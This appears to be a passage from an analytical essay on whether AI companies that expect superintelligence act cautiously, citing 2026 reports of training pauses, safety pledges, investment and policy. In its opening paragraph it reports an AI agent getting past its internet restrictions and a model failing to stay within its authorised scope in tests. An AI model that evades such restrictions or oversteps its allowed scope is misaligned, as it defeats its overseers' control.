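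OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent being trained got past its internet restrictions. This time it said it would pause all other tool-use training of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

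These decisions count against the critics' strongest claim, that people who expect superintelligence would accept any harm to get there sooner. They are weaker evidence that the belief itself encourages caution. A company with no opinion about superintelligence might also stop work if its product had broken into another firm, if only to avoid lawsuits and regulation. The pauses with a known length were also short. By comparison, in one of Bostrom's scenarios, even a planner who counted only people now alive would wait 1.3 years once a capable system existed.

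Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) is better evidence of what a believer thinks, because he argues for a slower pace in general and not only for repairs after an accident. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Outside evaluators may find reasons to stop, but their presence alone does not slow a company down. The other two steps would directly affect the pace, but they depend on rivals and governments.

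Anthropic had moved the other way in February. It dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The two decisions are consistent if its leaders think a pause is useful only when others join in. They also fit a company that favours caution mainly when it wouldn't lose ground to competitors, and we can't tell from its public statements which description is right.

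Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). In *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026), the Associated Press reports that President Trump refused to slow the industry down. Neither the spending nor the refusal depends on belief in a singularity. A company that expected only ordinary profits from renting out computers would also build data centres, and a government might refuse to slow down in order to stay ahead of China.

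All these pauses were meant to keep AI systems under control, the kind of safety that people worried about superintelligence already put first. They don't show how the same companies treat harms unrelated to the transition, such as low pay for content moderators or air pollution near a power plant. A more direct test would be whether a company that expects superintelligence within a few years would delay a data centre to install pollution controls that no regulator requires.
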